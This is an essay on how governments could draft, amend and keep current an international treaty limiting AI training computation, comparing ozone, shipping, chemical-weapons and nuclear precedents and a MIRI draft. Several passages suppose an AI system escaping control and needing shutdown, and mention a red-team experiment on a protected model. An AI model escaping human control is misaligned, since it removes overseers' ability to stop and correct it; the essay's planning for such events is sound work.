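Governments traditionally change a treaty by agreeing on an amendment, which each of them then ratifies. Countries adopted the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases on 15 October 2016. It entered into force on 1 January 2019 (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019), but only for countries that had ratified it. China joined in 2021 and the United States in October 2022. If an AI limit changed at that speed, American companies could keep training at the old limit for about six years.

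Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and have negotiated new space treaties instead. Under their own draft, amendments need no ratification and take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them, so two governments could change the text within hours. The other parties receive an explanation and may send recommendations, which the Council can ignore. A country that dislikes the result can only leave, which takes a year and means losing its large chip clusters.

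A review conference gives governments a fixed date to discuss changes. Under the MIRI draft it meets every three years, so if the discovery came at a random moment, the parties would wait 18 months on average and three years at most. The conference couldn't change the limit, because that power belongs to the Council. Review conferences can also fail to produce an agreed final document, as those on the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 2015 and 2022.

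The 2023 treaty's yearly conference would cut the average wait to six months, but the treaty has no amendment clause and no procedure for adopting a new threshold. Miotti leaves adjustments to an international agency that the parties promise only to negotiate about. Until that agency exists, the ordinary rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, so a new threshold would bind only the countries that accepted it.

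### Counting silence as consent

Shipping had a worse version of this problem. The Safety of Life at Sea Convention sets rules for ships on matters such as lifeboats and fire protection. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force, mostly because officials had no urgent reason to send in the paperwork.

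The 1974 version instead lets changes to most of the technical rules take effect unless enough governments object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. After the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopts a change, governments normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The change is blocked if more than a third of them object, or if those objecting represent at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the period ends.

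The agency can move quickly by its own standards. After the attacks of September 2001, it wrote a new security code for ships and ports, adopted it in December 2002 and brought it into force on 1 July 2004. Proposals must also normally circulate for six months before adoption, so the old AI limit would stay in place for at least two years after our discovery.

Tacit acceptance also lets a government that objects in time stay outside the change. This is tolerable in shipping because a ship under an objecting country's flag still has to meet the rules of the ports it visits, but a training run requires no such visits. The country that objected to a lower limit on training would probably be the one that wanted to exceed it, so tacit acceptance suits incident reports and technical standards better than a ban.

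### Adjustments to the ozone limits

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can decide at a meeting, based on regular scientific assessments, to cut production of a listed chemical further, and the change doesn't need ratification. A proposal must go out six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus first and can use a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. The decision binds every party, with no opt-out, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it, under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

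The resulting edits can be tiny. One change in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which was held in Vienna in December 1995, replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in a formula that capped a group of CFC substitutes. That figure is in an article, which suggests that a number can safely stay in the body of a treaty if the treaty provides an easier procedure for changing it. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) set 5 August 1996 as the effective date for that meeting's changes to three of the annexes, eight months after the vote. The previous round took ten months, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

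Changing the text in response to the AI discovery would take 14 months, with six months' notice and eight months' delay, if the annual meeting falls at the right time. If the parties have just missed the deadline for proposals, they would wait another year.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the Protocol already lists, and adding a new one takes an amendment. A United Nations notice shows that the parties used both procedures at a meeting in September 1997. The adjustments were due to take effect six months after the notice, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force in November 1999. An AI agreement could make the same distinction. The parties could adjust a training limit to deal with a sevenfold gain in training, but a discovery that made models stronger without any training would need a new rule and therefore an amendment.

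Washington and Beijing would dislike the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. In an amendment published by UNEP, the parties replaced the consumption requirement with a majority of the developing countries that receive special treatment and a majority of everyone else. The largest producer therefore has no veto. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, though the possibility of losing a vote probably helps. They also had substitutes for most of the chemicals and a fund that pays poorer countries to switch. A government told to stop its most advanced AI projects would have no substitute for them and no such fund.

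### Technical changes to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from administrative or technical changes, which follow a simpler procedure under Article XV. Scher and colleagues mention that their draft could borrow this distinction. An amendment fails if a single country votes against it. A technical change goes first to the Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, which has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, so the procedure takes about a year when everyone cooperates.

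Governments first used the procedure to add chemicals to the Schedules after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of these nerve agents in October 2018, and the Council endorsed the proposal by consensus in January 2019. The Council turned down a separate list from Russia, which then objected to the Western one. A single objection sends a proposal to the yearly conference of all the parties, and in November 2019 the conference adopted the Western list and most of the Russian one. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal.

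The delay did little harm, because the Convention's general definition already covered Novichok agents. An AI training limit has no wider ban to supplement it, so a training run below the old limit remains lawful until the limit changes. The Convention's drafters also excluded some subjects from the simple procedure, including the rules on challenge inspections, because a seemingly technical update might otherwise remove a protection that a government had bargained for.

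### The thirty-day power

The MIRI draft gives the Director-General of its technical body an emergency power to change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs supervision and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The table applies this procedure and the older ones to the sevenfold discovery.

| Procedure | How long the old limit stays in place | Who can stop the change |
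|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification (Kigali) | 26 months after adoption, and about six years for the United States | Any country, for itself |
| Review conference (MIRI draft) | 18 months on average, three years at most | Either Council member |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping) | At least 24 months | A third of the parties or half of world tonnage, and any country for itself |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | 14 to 26 months | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries |
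| Technical change (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 12 months, or nearly 20 in the Novichok case | One country can send it to the conference |
| Emergency power (MIRI draft) | No time at first, but the old limit returns after 30 days without approval | Either Council member |

Only the emergency power is faster than a twelve-day training run. The others would be useful for keeping up with gradual progress, but after a sudden discovery, a one-year process would be hardly better than a two-year one.

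The emergency power has its own weakness once the thirty days are over. If an American company made the discovery, the American government would have a good reason to veto the lower limit, because the old one would let the company use the new method at full scale. The ban would return to 10^24 FLOP. China couldn't call a run just below that level a violation, so it would have no right to take protective actions under the agreement. It could ask for a challenge inspection, but that also needs American consent.

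China could still respond by having its inspectors refuse every American run above 10^22 FLOP until Washington accepted the lower ban. The new method also wouldn't be on the list of approved techniques, and China could veto adding it. A dispute between the two governments would therefore stop the training inside declared data centres.

Outside them, a veto does real damage. The allowance for unsupervised chips goes back from two H100s to 16. With the new method, 16 H100s would match a 10^24 FLOP run made with the old one in about 104 days rather than two years, which makes a secret project much easier to hide. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and with the new method they do the work of runs seven times as large. The boundaries of restricted research would also return to where they were, which might let other laboratories study the discovery.

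The wording doesn't settle whether a government can veto the change during the thirty days. The emergency clause suggests not, but another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and mentions no exception. It is also unclear whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on the thirty-first day. If so, the power could last as long as the Director-General stays in office, and a single government could prevent their removal, since that appears to need consensus. One sentence on each question would be enough, and the drafters should add both before anyone makes a discovery they want to protect.

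### Reversing the default

Alternatively, the Director-General's change could stand unless every member of the Council rejected it. In our example, the ban would stay at 1.4×10^23 FLOP unless both China and the United States wanted it raised.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this rule for trade disputes. Under the trade agreement it replaced in 1995, the losing country could block a ruling. Now a ruling stands unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it. This worked well for about twenty years. Then the United States began to block the appointment of judges to the appeals body, because each appointment needed consensus. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a case, so a losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing it. The MIRI draft has the same weak point, because both governments must agree on every Director-General. If the Director-General's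 decisions were hard to reverse, each government would look for a candidate who would never make one.

Governments would also have good reasons to refuse the reversed rule at the start. MIRI expects that the Council may only ever have two members, the United States and China. An international official and one superpower could then together close down projects in the other. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger for chips that enforce agreed rules. Under majority voting, other countries could agree on rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason, but note that the member most willing to take risks would then decide how cautious everyone is.

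Their alternative is to let the rules themselves expire. Each set of rules for the chips would last about three months. Replacing it would need every approver's signature, but a majority could extend the existing set, so no government could threaten the system by refusing to sign. Extension by majority wouldn't work for a council of two, where a majority means both members, and in a council of three, any two members could threaten the third.

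Their other suggestion, stricter default rules that apply when the current ones expire, translates better into a treaty. If the two governments couldn't agree on a limit after an emergency change, the limit would fall to a level both had accepted when they signed, such as 10^22 FLOP, replacing both the old number and the Director-General's. The inspectors' mutual refusals would produce about the same result anyway, but this rule could also cover the unsupervised chips. Both governments would dislike the lower limit, which would give them a reason to negotiate. However, a government with little AI industry to lose could cause the deadlock on purpose.

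A clause that both governments might accept would therefore need limits of its own:

> The Director-General may lower a limit at once, by no more than a factor of ten in any year. The lower limit applies equally to all parties and lasts for 180 days. If the Executive Council has not agreed on a limit by then, a panel of three scientists shall decide, within 30 days, whether the evidence supports the change. The lower limit continues until they have decided. Raising a limit requires consensus.

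The factor of ten leaves room for a discovery like the transformer but stops an official from banning AI research in a single step. The parties would have to approve a list of scientists when they sign and draw the panel from it by lot, since otherwise one of them could refuse to appoint anybody. The panel could still be wrong, and a superpower could ignore it, though ignoring a published scientific finding would do the superpower more political damage than a silent veto.

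### Parliaments ratify a text, not its later versions

Even if both governments accept a fast procedure, their own law may not recognise the changes made through it. A parliament approves the treaty as written, so when an international body changes a number two years later, a company may ask a judge whether the new number is law.

An American court faced a version of this question in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had to stop making it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. The parties decided how much the United States could use, and under what conditions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s rule for 2005 because it thought the rule allowed more new gas than those decisions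 permitted.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the group. It held that decisions the parties had made after ratification were political commitments, which other countries could pursue through diplomacy but American courts could not enforce as law. Reading them as binding law would also have raised a constitutional problem, because an international meeting would in effect have been making American law without Congress.

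The ruling concerned decisions on exemptions. The Protocol's adjustments have a firmer place in American law, because Congress had defined the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act as including adjustments and had told the EPA to speed up its own schedule when the parties sped up theirs. Britain has solved the problem for shipping in a similar way. Since 2015, ministers have been able to write regulations that refer to an international maritime rule in its current version, so that a change to the rule also changes British law.

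An AI agreement would need the same kind of statute. It could prohibit any training run above the treaty's current limit, as long as that limit was between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The corrected limit of 1.4×10^23 would fall inside that range, so it would bind companies immediately. The government would have to go back to the legislature for any limit outside the range. The range would also partly answer the constitutional objection, since lawmakers would have approved every limit within it.

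Scholefield and colleagues point to precedents in President Biden's executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047, which both left domestic officials to update thresholds. Those officials answer to a government that voters can remove. American legislators would find it harder to give that power to a Director-General whom Beijing had helped choose, and some would vote against the agreement for that reason alone.

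### How flexible an agreement can be before nobody trusts it

Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, has studied why some treaties are easier to change or leave than others. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models two governments that would both gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. If they sign permanently, one of them may find itself with a bad deal. If they sign for a fixed period and then renegotiate, they can learn how the agreement works and correct the division. But each renegotiation takes resources, so a shorter term isn't always better. A shorter term is also less useful when governments can't tell the agreement's effects from those of other events.

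Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Countries such as Italy and West Germany, which were giving up the chance to build nuclear weapons, didn't know how much that would harm their security or their civilian nuclear industries. The compromise was a term of 25 years, followed by a conference on how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, which the flexible initial term had made possible.

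The same flexibility also makes promises less believable. A government will leave its data centres idle only if it expects its rival to do the same next year. If the rival can easily get the limit raised or leave the agreement, the government will sensibly keep engineers and chips ready for a race. Once both sides do this, the agreement becomes fragile, because either could restart quickly.

Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule on the grounds that it makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But a government that wants a looser limit can in effect get one by blocking any tightening while training methods improve.

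An AI ban should therefore be easier to tighten than to relax. Easy tightening doesn't weaken anyone's belief that the other side will stay bound, but it makes it harder for governments to know what they are signing. A government that accepts a ban at 10^24 FLOP might a few years later be under a ban at 10^21, which would leave its AI companies with only old models to sell. Koremenos's argument suggests that such a government will want either a fixed term or a way out.

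### Fixed terms and conditions for relaxing the limits

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues describe what might justify lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, but they put no such condition in the articles. Finke, writing in July 2026, found that none of the older agreements he surveyed specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Most only explain how an individual country can leave.

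A condition for relaxing the limits should be accurate (met only when the danger has fallen), easy to verify, acceptable to governments that care about their independence, and familiar from earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, and the conditions he considers show how hard it is to combine with the rest. An absence of AI accidents is easy to check, but it provides little evidence about the safety of systems that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident. A single international project to develop AI would reduce the pressure to race, but if the limits could rise only after a particular country had joined, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

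Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits on the basis of the first result would have done so before anyone found the weakness.

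Finke therefore recommends that the parties impose the limits now and decide on the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then vote on them, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This suits a text written in advance, because the drafter doesn't have to guess in 2026 what safety research will look like in the 2030s.

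The weak point is the end of the five years, because an extension needs agreement and a party that wants to resume training can refuse. Finke himself warns, in discussing fixed terms, that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final years preparing, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would lobby around that date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it for the full five years in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

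A safer version would keep the date, but if the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, the limits would continue for two more years at a time. Any party could then leave on shorter notice, but none could end the agreement for the others by refusing to agree. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, one country's notice ended the treaty for every party two years later. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on warships expired at the end of 1936.

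### Writing the notice period as a calculation

Withdrawal periods vary widely across the three AI texts that include them. Finke recommends four months, Miotti's treaty requires six and the MIRI draft requires twelve.

Finke worries about a rival outside the agreement, so he doesn't want the notice period to last longer than the rival would take to build a data centre. Scher and colleagues worry about the member that leaves, so they prefer a long period, which gives time to make sure it can't build superintelligence afterwards. During the twelve months they propose, the departing member must hand over its chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them unusable. A drafter has to decide which danger the clause addresses before choosing the length of the period.

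The length of Finke's notice period depends on the size of the limit as well as the speed of construction. He assumes that a forbidden run would need roughly an entire large American data centre. Under the MIRI draft, a thousand H100s would be enough, and a company could probably install those in an existing building within weeks. The same reasoning would give a notice period of weeks, which is hardly a commitment. The sevenfold discovery would make the necessary building smaller still. At a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, a short notice period can't serve the purpose Finke gives it, and the rule that a leaving country gives up its chips becomes much more important.

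For an agreement with a high limit, the text can contain the calculation in place of the number. The members also lose some time before they notice the construction. If a data centre takes four months to build and satellites reveal it after one, the members have only three months left, so a four-month notice period is already too long. The clause could read:

> A party may withdraw by giving notice. The notice period is the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre able to complete a training run at the limit in Annex 1 within 90 days, less the time the parties need to detect its construction. The technical body shall publish both times every six months. If it has not published them for a year, the notice period is three months. A later change does not affect a notice already given.

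Negotiators who opened this text in 2029 would know which two facts to look up. The three-month fallback covers cases where the technical body fails to publish or a government stops it from publishing. A minimum of perhaps 30 days would also be sensible, so that the period can't shrink to nothing as construction gets faster.

The last sentence of the clause is there because governments disagree about how to count notice periods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would be out of the treaty the next day. Many governments replied that it had to start the three months again, and the parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. An AI agreement should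 state that a party that suspends its notice has to start the period again from the first day.

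## Keeping a draft current before adoption and using it in a crisis

Until governments adopt a draft, it stays current only if somebody keeps revising it. In an emergency, officials may have only a few days to decide how much of it they can still use. Two older cases, one about nuclear accidents and one about refrigerant gases, give some idea of how usable a text remains when it is drafted in advance.

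### The conventions that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Government experts drafted two conventions in about four weeks that summer, and governments opened them for signature in Vienna on 26 September. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets the terms on which countries send help. The notification convention entered into force in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987.

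The experts could work quickly partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects, in January 1984 for assistance and January 1985 for reporting accidents. These were non-binding models that neighbouring countries could use when making their own arrangements.

Much of the guidelines' practical content went into the conventions. The assistance guidelines already covered who directs foreign rescue teams, who pays them, what legal protection they have and who is liable if they cause damage, and the assistance convention has an article on each. The reporting guidelines already listed what a neighbouring country needs to know, such as the time and place of the accident and the kind of radioactivity released.

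The experts changed the politics of the guidelines more than the technical content, turning voluntary advice into a legal duty towards any country that might be affected. The guidelines had encouraged neighbouring countries to agree beforehand which events to report, but the convention requires notice of any release across a border that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, a phrase it doesn't define. The experts also let countries report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, so the nuclear powers could promise to report accidents with weapons without accepting a duty to do so.

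Chernobyl led to international nuclear safety norms, as Wilkinson and colleagues say, but governments took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a convention on the harder subject of the safety of the reactors themselves. The subjects on which they agreed quickly were those that already had a text, and these were also the least controversial.

### Was the Kigali text really ready?

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs, as evidence that having a text ready speeds up agreement. They are roughly right that the draft was ready years early. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own later that year. These three countries then submitted a revised version almost every year until 2015.

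The claim about speed is doubtful. The main obstacle was political, and it began to ease in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on HFCs. By 2015 India, the European Union and a group of island states had also put forward texts, so negotiators had four to reconcile. That November the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016, which took them another eleven months to finish.

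The final amendment kept the approach of the early proposals, but the dates and the division of the burden had to change to fit the politics of 2016. The North American proposal of 2010 would have cut rich countries' use of HFCs to 15% of a baseline by 2033. The amendment keeps the 15% but gives them until 2036. The North American proposals had one timetable for all developing countries, while the amendment has two, with India and several hot or oil-producing countries starting four years later than China.

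Neither field changed quickly. The physics of a radioactive cloud was the same in 1986 as in 1984, and HFCs warmed the planet in 2016 just as they had in 2009. By contrast, if the computation needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, a limit on training computation would be about 19 times too high by the time it was as old as the assistance guidelines were in September 1986. After seven years, the time the HFC proposals took to be adopted, it would be 2,187 times too high.

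The Chernobyl precedent supports a prepared text on AI incidents much better than a prepared ban on training. If an AI system escapes control, one government needs to tell another when and where it happened, which model is involved, what it can reach and what has been switched off. That list probably won't change much in three years, and Washington and Beijing already have a channel for such reports. The Kigali case mostly supports keeping a draft current, since the text's sponsors revised it for six years before anyone adopted it.

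### What one revision of MIRI's treaty changed

MIRI's treaty exists in two versions, so comparing them shows what a revision changed in a real AI draft. The undated text on the website of If Anyone Builds It is probably the older one, because the paper by Scher and colleagues corrects mistakes in it. For example, the website dates the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, to 1988, and the paper gives the correct year, 1998.

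| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Usual decision | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Permission for a medium-sized training run | No reply within 30 days counts as approval, though the agency can extend the time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
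| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Restricted research | Anything that improves frontier methods, and all AI beyond machine learning | Only what would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Checks on researchers | Their employment and whereabouts | Their employment |
| Chip production | Tracked | Tracked, and the Council may cap it |
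| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | The members of the Council |
| Ban, post-training limit, monitoring level and chip limit | 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP, and 16 H100s | The same |

The revision changed the parts of the text that seem least likely to become outdated and kept every number. That is reasonable, since both texts date from the same year and the technology had hardly changed between them. The changes also show that institutional clauses can't be assumed safe for decades. New chips won't make a fifteen-seat council obsolete, but drafters can decide that the superpowers would never accept one.

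The website's notes made this change easier. They describe an alternative to the main text that starts with only the United States and China, and explain that it would require each country to give up less autonomy. The paper is built around that alternative. Notes about rejected options are worth keeping because a later drafter may need one of those options.

A footnote on the website explains that 16 chips is twice the limit the book had called clearly safe. The revision also dropped this point, so a negotiator who reads only the paper wouldn't know that the drafters' colleagues had published a stricter figure.

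It may also have introduced a legal problem. Article I on the website begins "Each Party to this Treaty shall not develop", while the paper has "does not develop". Treaty lawyers normally use "shall" for a binding duty. The paper uses "shall" in other articles, so a government could argue that the central promise only describes what the parties intend. A judge would probably reject this argument, but governments would not want to have it during a crisis.

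### Looking after a draft

A draft needs a named owner, which should be an organisation that will still exist in five years. The IAEA owned its guidelines, and the HFC proposals had three governments with diplomats who attended every meeting. The AI drafts belong to small research groups that can run out of money or lose interest. A government safety institute would last longer and have officials' attention, but it might not be free to work on a ban that its own government opposes. A practical compromise is for a research group to write the text and an institute to check the numbers.

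Every number should come with a date, a reason and a source, so that a stranger can correct it. For the chip limit, the note might read:

> The figure of 16 H100s dates from November 2025. It was chosen because 16 H100s running at full speed, which NVIDIA states is 989 trillion operations per second each, need two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The figure should be recalculated whenever the training limit changes.

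The owner should also list the assumptions behind the text, each with an event that would prove it wrong. A list for the MIRI draft could start like this.

| Assumption in 2025 | Event that would prove it wrong | Articles to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models can't do much to advance research towards superintelligence | Models make large contributions to designing their successors | IV, VII and VIII |
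| Large training runs need fast links between machines | Somebody trains a model above 10^24 FLOP over ordinary internet connections | V and VII |
| Strong AI needs many specialised chips | A new method produces a strong model on consumer computers | IV to VII |
| About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough to interview | AI systems do most of the research | IX and X |
| No government has a large secret data centre | An intelligence agency finds one | V and X |

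The first assumption may already have failed, since OpenAI's chief scientist says AI helped design the company's latest models. With a list like this, the owner would have known to reopen three articles in the autumn of 2026. Without it, somebody has to notice the problem while rereading more than a dozen articles.

The owner should revise the draft on a fixed schedule as well as in response to events. If progress is threefold a year and the owner recalculates the limits every six months, gradual progress will never make a limit more than about 1.7 times too high. A breakthrough should prompt an additional revision. Each version should carry a number and a date after which nobody should use its figures without checking them. The website text has neither, so an official who downloaded it in a hurry might plan for a fifteen-member council that MIRI dropped in a later paper.

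Exercises will reveal problems that readers miss. The IAEA still tests the 1986 conventions with simulated accidents, the largest every few years. An exercise for an AI draft could give officials the text, an invented incident and three days, and record which clauses they reopened. Ideally, American and Chinese officials would do this in the same room, but one government can practise alone, with some of its staff playing the other side. The two governments would also need equally authoritative English and Chinese texts, and translators should agree on a Chinese equivalent for terms such as "training run" well before an emergency.

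The owner also needs versions for different crises. Wilkinson and colleagues take three kinds of risk from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. For malicious use, such as somebody using AI to make a pathogen, the text should concentrate on access to dangerous models. If a system malfunctions and escapes control, governments need a way to shut it down and to check that the other side has done the same. If several large AI providers fail at once and bring down banks or hospitals, financial and health regulators should act, and a ban on training would not help. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that one incident can set off others, so the versions should share definitions and contact points that let governments combine them.

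### Signing a short text first

Governments could sign a page or two within days and negotiate the rest afterwards. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers for five years while they worked on a permanent treaty. A freeze is quick to write because nobody has to calculate the right level. They signed the permanent treaty, SALT II, two years after the freeze expired, and the United States never ratified it. An interim deal with Iran in November 2013 went better. It limited parts of the country's nuclear programme for six months, and the parties extended it until they reached a full agreement in July 2015.

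An interim text for AI could look like this:

> For 90 days, each party shall stop all AI training in every data centre that holds more than 10,000 AI chips, and shall give the other party a list of those data centres within ten days. The parties may extend this period once, by 90 days.

The clause sets no FLOP limit, which could go out of date. Its threshold of 10,000 chips is based on the size of the smallest sites that intelligence agencies can probably find, so each government could check much of the other's list without inspectors. The limit on extensions puts pressure on negotiators to finish.

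The interim text would be much weaker than the MIRI draft. A site with 9,999 H100s at full speed could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and nobody could be sure that a listed data centre had stopped training until inspectors arrived. The text also wouldn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists, so in a crisis caused by such a model, it would need to require switching off that model and any copies.

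#### The staged path

The MIRI draft's staged path from transparency measures to a full halt is slower. Scher and colleagues argue that arms control has usually developed in stages and that governments could begin now. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, MIRI had advised against smaller steps, arguing that the situation was already out of hand and might not become clearer before it was too late.

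The case for adopting an agreement in stages is strong when the text is going out of date. Once governments adopt even a weak first stage, that part is no longer waiting for adoption. The agreement then has members, a meeting and perhaps a few technical staff, who could keep the thresholds for later stages up to date even if nobody had accepted them yet. After Chernobyl, governments had the IAEA to do this kind of work, but no comparable body exists for AI.

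Governments might stop at an early stage. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests partly because these were hard to detect. A complete ban opened for signature 33 years later and still isn't in force. Governments might not have that long with AI, and one that had signed a transparency agreement could use it as an excuse for doing nothing more. Each stage should therefore set a date on which the parties must vote publicly on the next one.

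### The day somebody needs it

Officials should first ask whether any prepared text suits the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the effective response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: the harm hit all the major powers, institutions already existed, the facts were reasonably clear, and a few bodies had the authority to act. If Washington and Beijing are accusing each other of causing an AI disaster, good drafting will not help, and they can probably sign no more than an incident report and a short pause.

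If a prepared text does fit, negotiators should check each clause against the list of assumptions. They can confirm a clause if no event on the list has undermined it. They should update the names of products and organisations, recalculate every number, however recent, and drop any clause that is unusable and can't be repaired in time.

| Part of the MIRI draft | What to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
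| Preamble, disputes, protection of whistleblowers | Confirm | Government lawyers |
| Promise not to build superintelligence | Confirm, but change "does not" to "shall not" | Government lawyers |
| Training and chip limits | Refill, using the formula in the notes | Technical officials |
| Examples of chip clusters, chip factories to monitor | Refill from current records | Technical officials |
| Ways of checking what chips are doing | Refill with methods that both sides have tested | Technical officials propose, ministers approve |
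| Seats on the Executive Council | Confirm or change | Heads of government |
| Sabotage or force as a last resort | Leave out of the first text unless both leaders want it | Heads of government |

Dropping the clause on force would weaken the draft, and MIRI would object, since the website's notes describe deterrence as core to the treaty. But countries would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have, and leaders are unlikely to agree within a week on terms for bombing each other's data centres.

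Technical teams from the two sides should calculate each limit separately and then compare results. If one team arrives at 3×10^22 FLOP and the other at 10^23, the parties can sign with the lower figure in force for 90 days while the teams work out why they differ, so that the disagreement doesn't delay the rest of the agreement. When the teams have finished, someone who wasn't in the negotiations should read the whole text, because changing one number can break a clause elsewhere.

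Negotiators also need the authority to sign. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign a treaty without special papers, while other officials normally need a document called full powers, which governments can prepare in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar domestic preparation, with predefined conditions that trigger emergency decision-making, formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes, and democratic oversight of both. The original drafters should be available by telephone to explain what they meant, but they shouldn't make decisions.

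### Is advance drafting worth the trouble?

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. By the time governments want an agreement, AI will be very different from the AI its drafters knew.
2. Clauses written for the old AI won't work for the new.
3. If the clauses don't work, the text saves no time.
4. Saving time is the only reason to write the text early.

The sceptic concludes that drafters should wait, or do something else.

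Unless governments act within months, AI will probably be very different by the time they do. But some old clauses may still work, because parts of a text become outdated at different rates. Rules can also outlive the agreement they came from. The online notes for If Anyone Builds It mention the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, whose rules governments carried into the World Trade Organization in the 1990s even though they replaced the institution around them.

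A calculation helps show whether a partly outdated draft saves time. **Every input below is invented.** Suppose a draft has 100 clauses of four kinds, and each usable clause saves a negotiating team some days of work.

| Kind of clause | Number of clauses | Chance of staying usable each year | Days saved by each usable clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and institutional | 40 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Definitions and verification | 30 | 85% | 5 |
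| Lists of products, factories and organisations | 20 | 70% | 3 |
| Numbers | 10 | 30% | 5 |

After three years, for instance, about 18 of the 30 clauses on definitions and verification (30 × 0.85^3) are still usable, and they save 92 days. Suppose also that checking each of the 100 clauses, usable or not, takes half a day, or 50 days in total.

| Age of the draft | Usable clauses | Days saved | Days saved after checking |
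|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 280 | 230 |
| 1 year | 82 | 204 | 154 |
| 3 years | 63 | 133 | 83 |
| 5 years | 53 | 95 | 45 |
| 10 years | 39 | 48 | −2 |

With these inputs, the draft is worth having for almost ten years. Just over half the clauses are still usable after five years, but they provide only about a third of the original savings, because the most durable clauses are ones a lawyer could copy from the Chemical Weapons Convention in an afternoon. The comparison of MIRI's two versions suggests that 98% is too high for institutional clauses. Upkeep matters more than durability here, since a three-year-old draft revised a year ago saves about as much as a one-year-old draft.

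The calculation also wrongly assumes that clauses fail independently. A method that trained strong models on a few ordinary computers would make most of the definitions, lists and numbers obsolete at once. If there were a 10% chance each year of such a method appearing, the average saving after three years would fall from 83 days to 52. In the cases where it appeared, the team would lose about 31 days, because it would spend 50 days checking a text that saved 19. A sensible team would look at the list of assumptions first and stop checking if the central one had failed.

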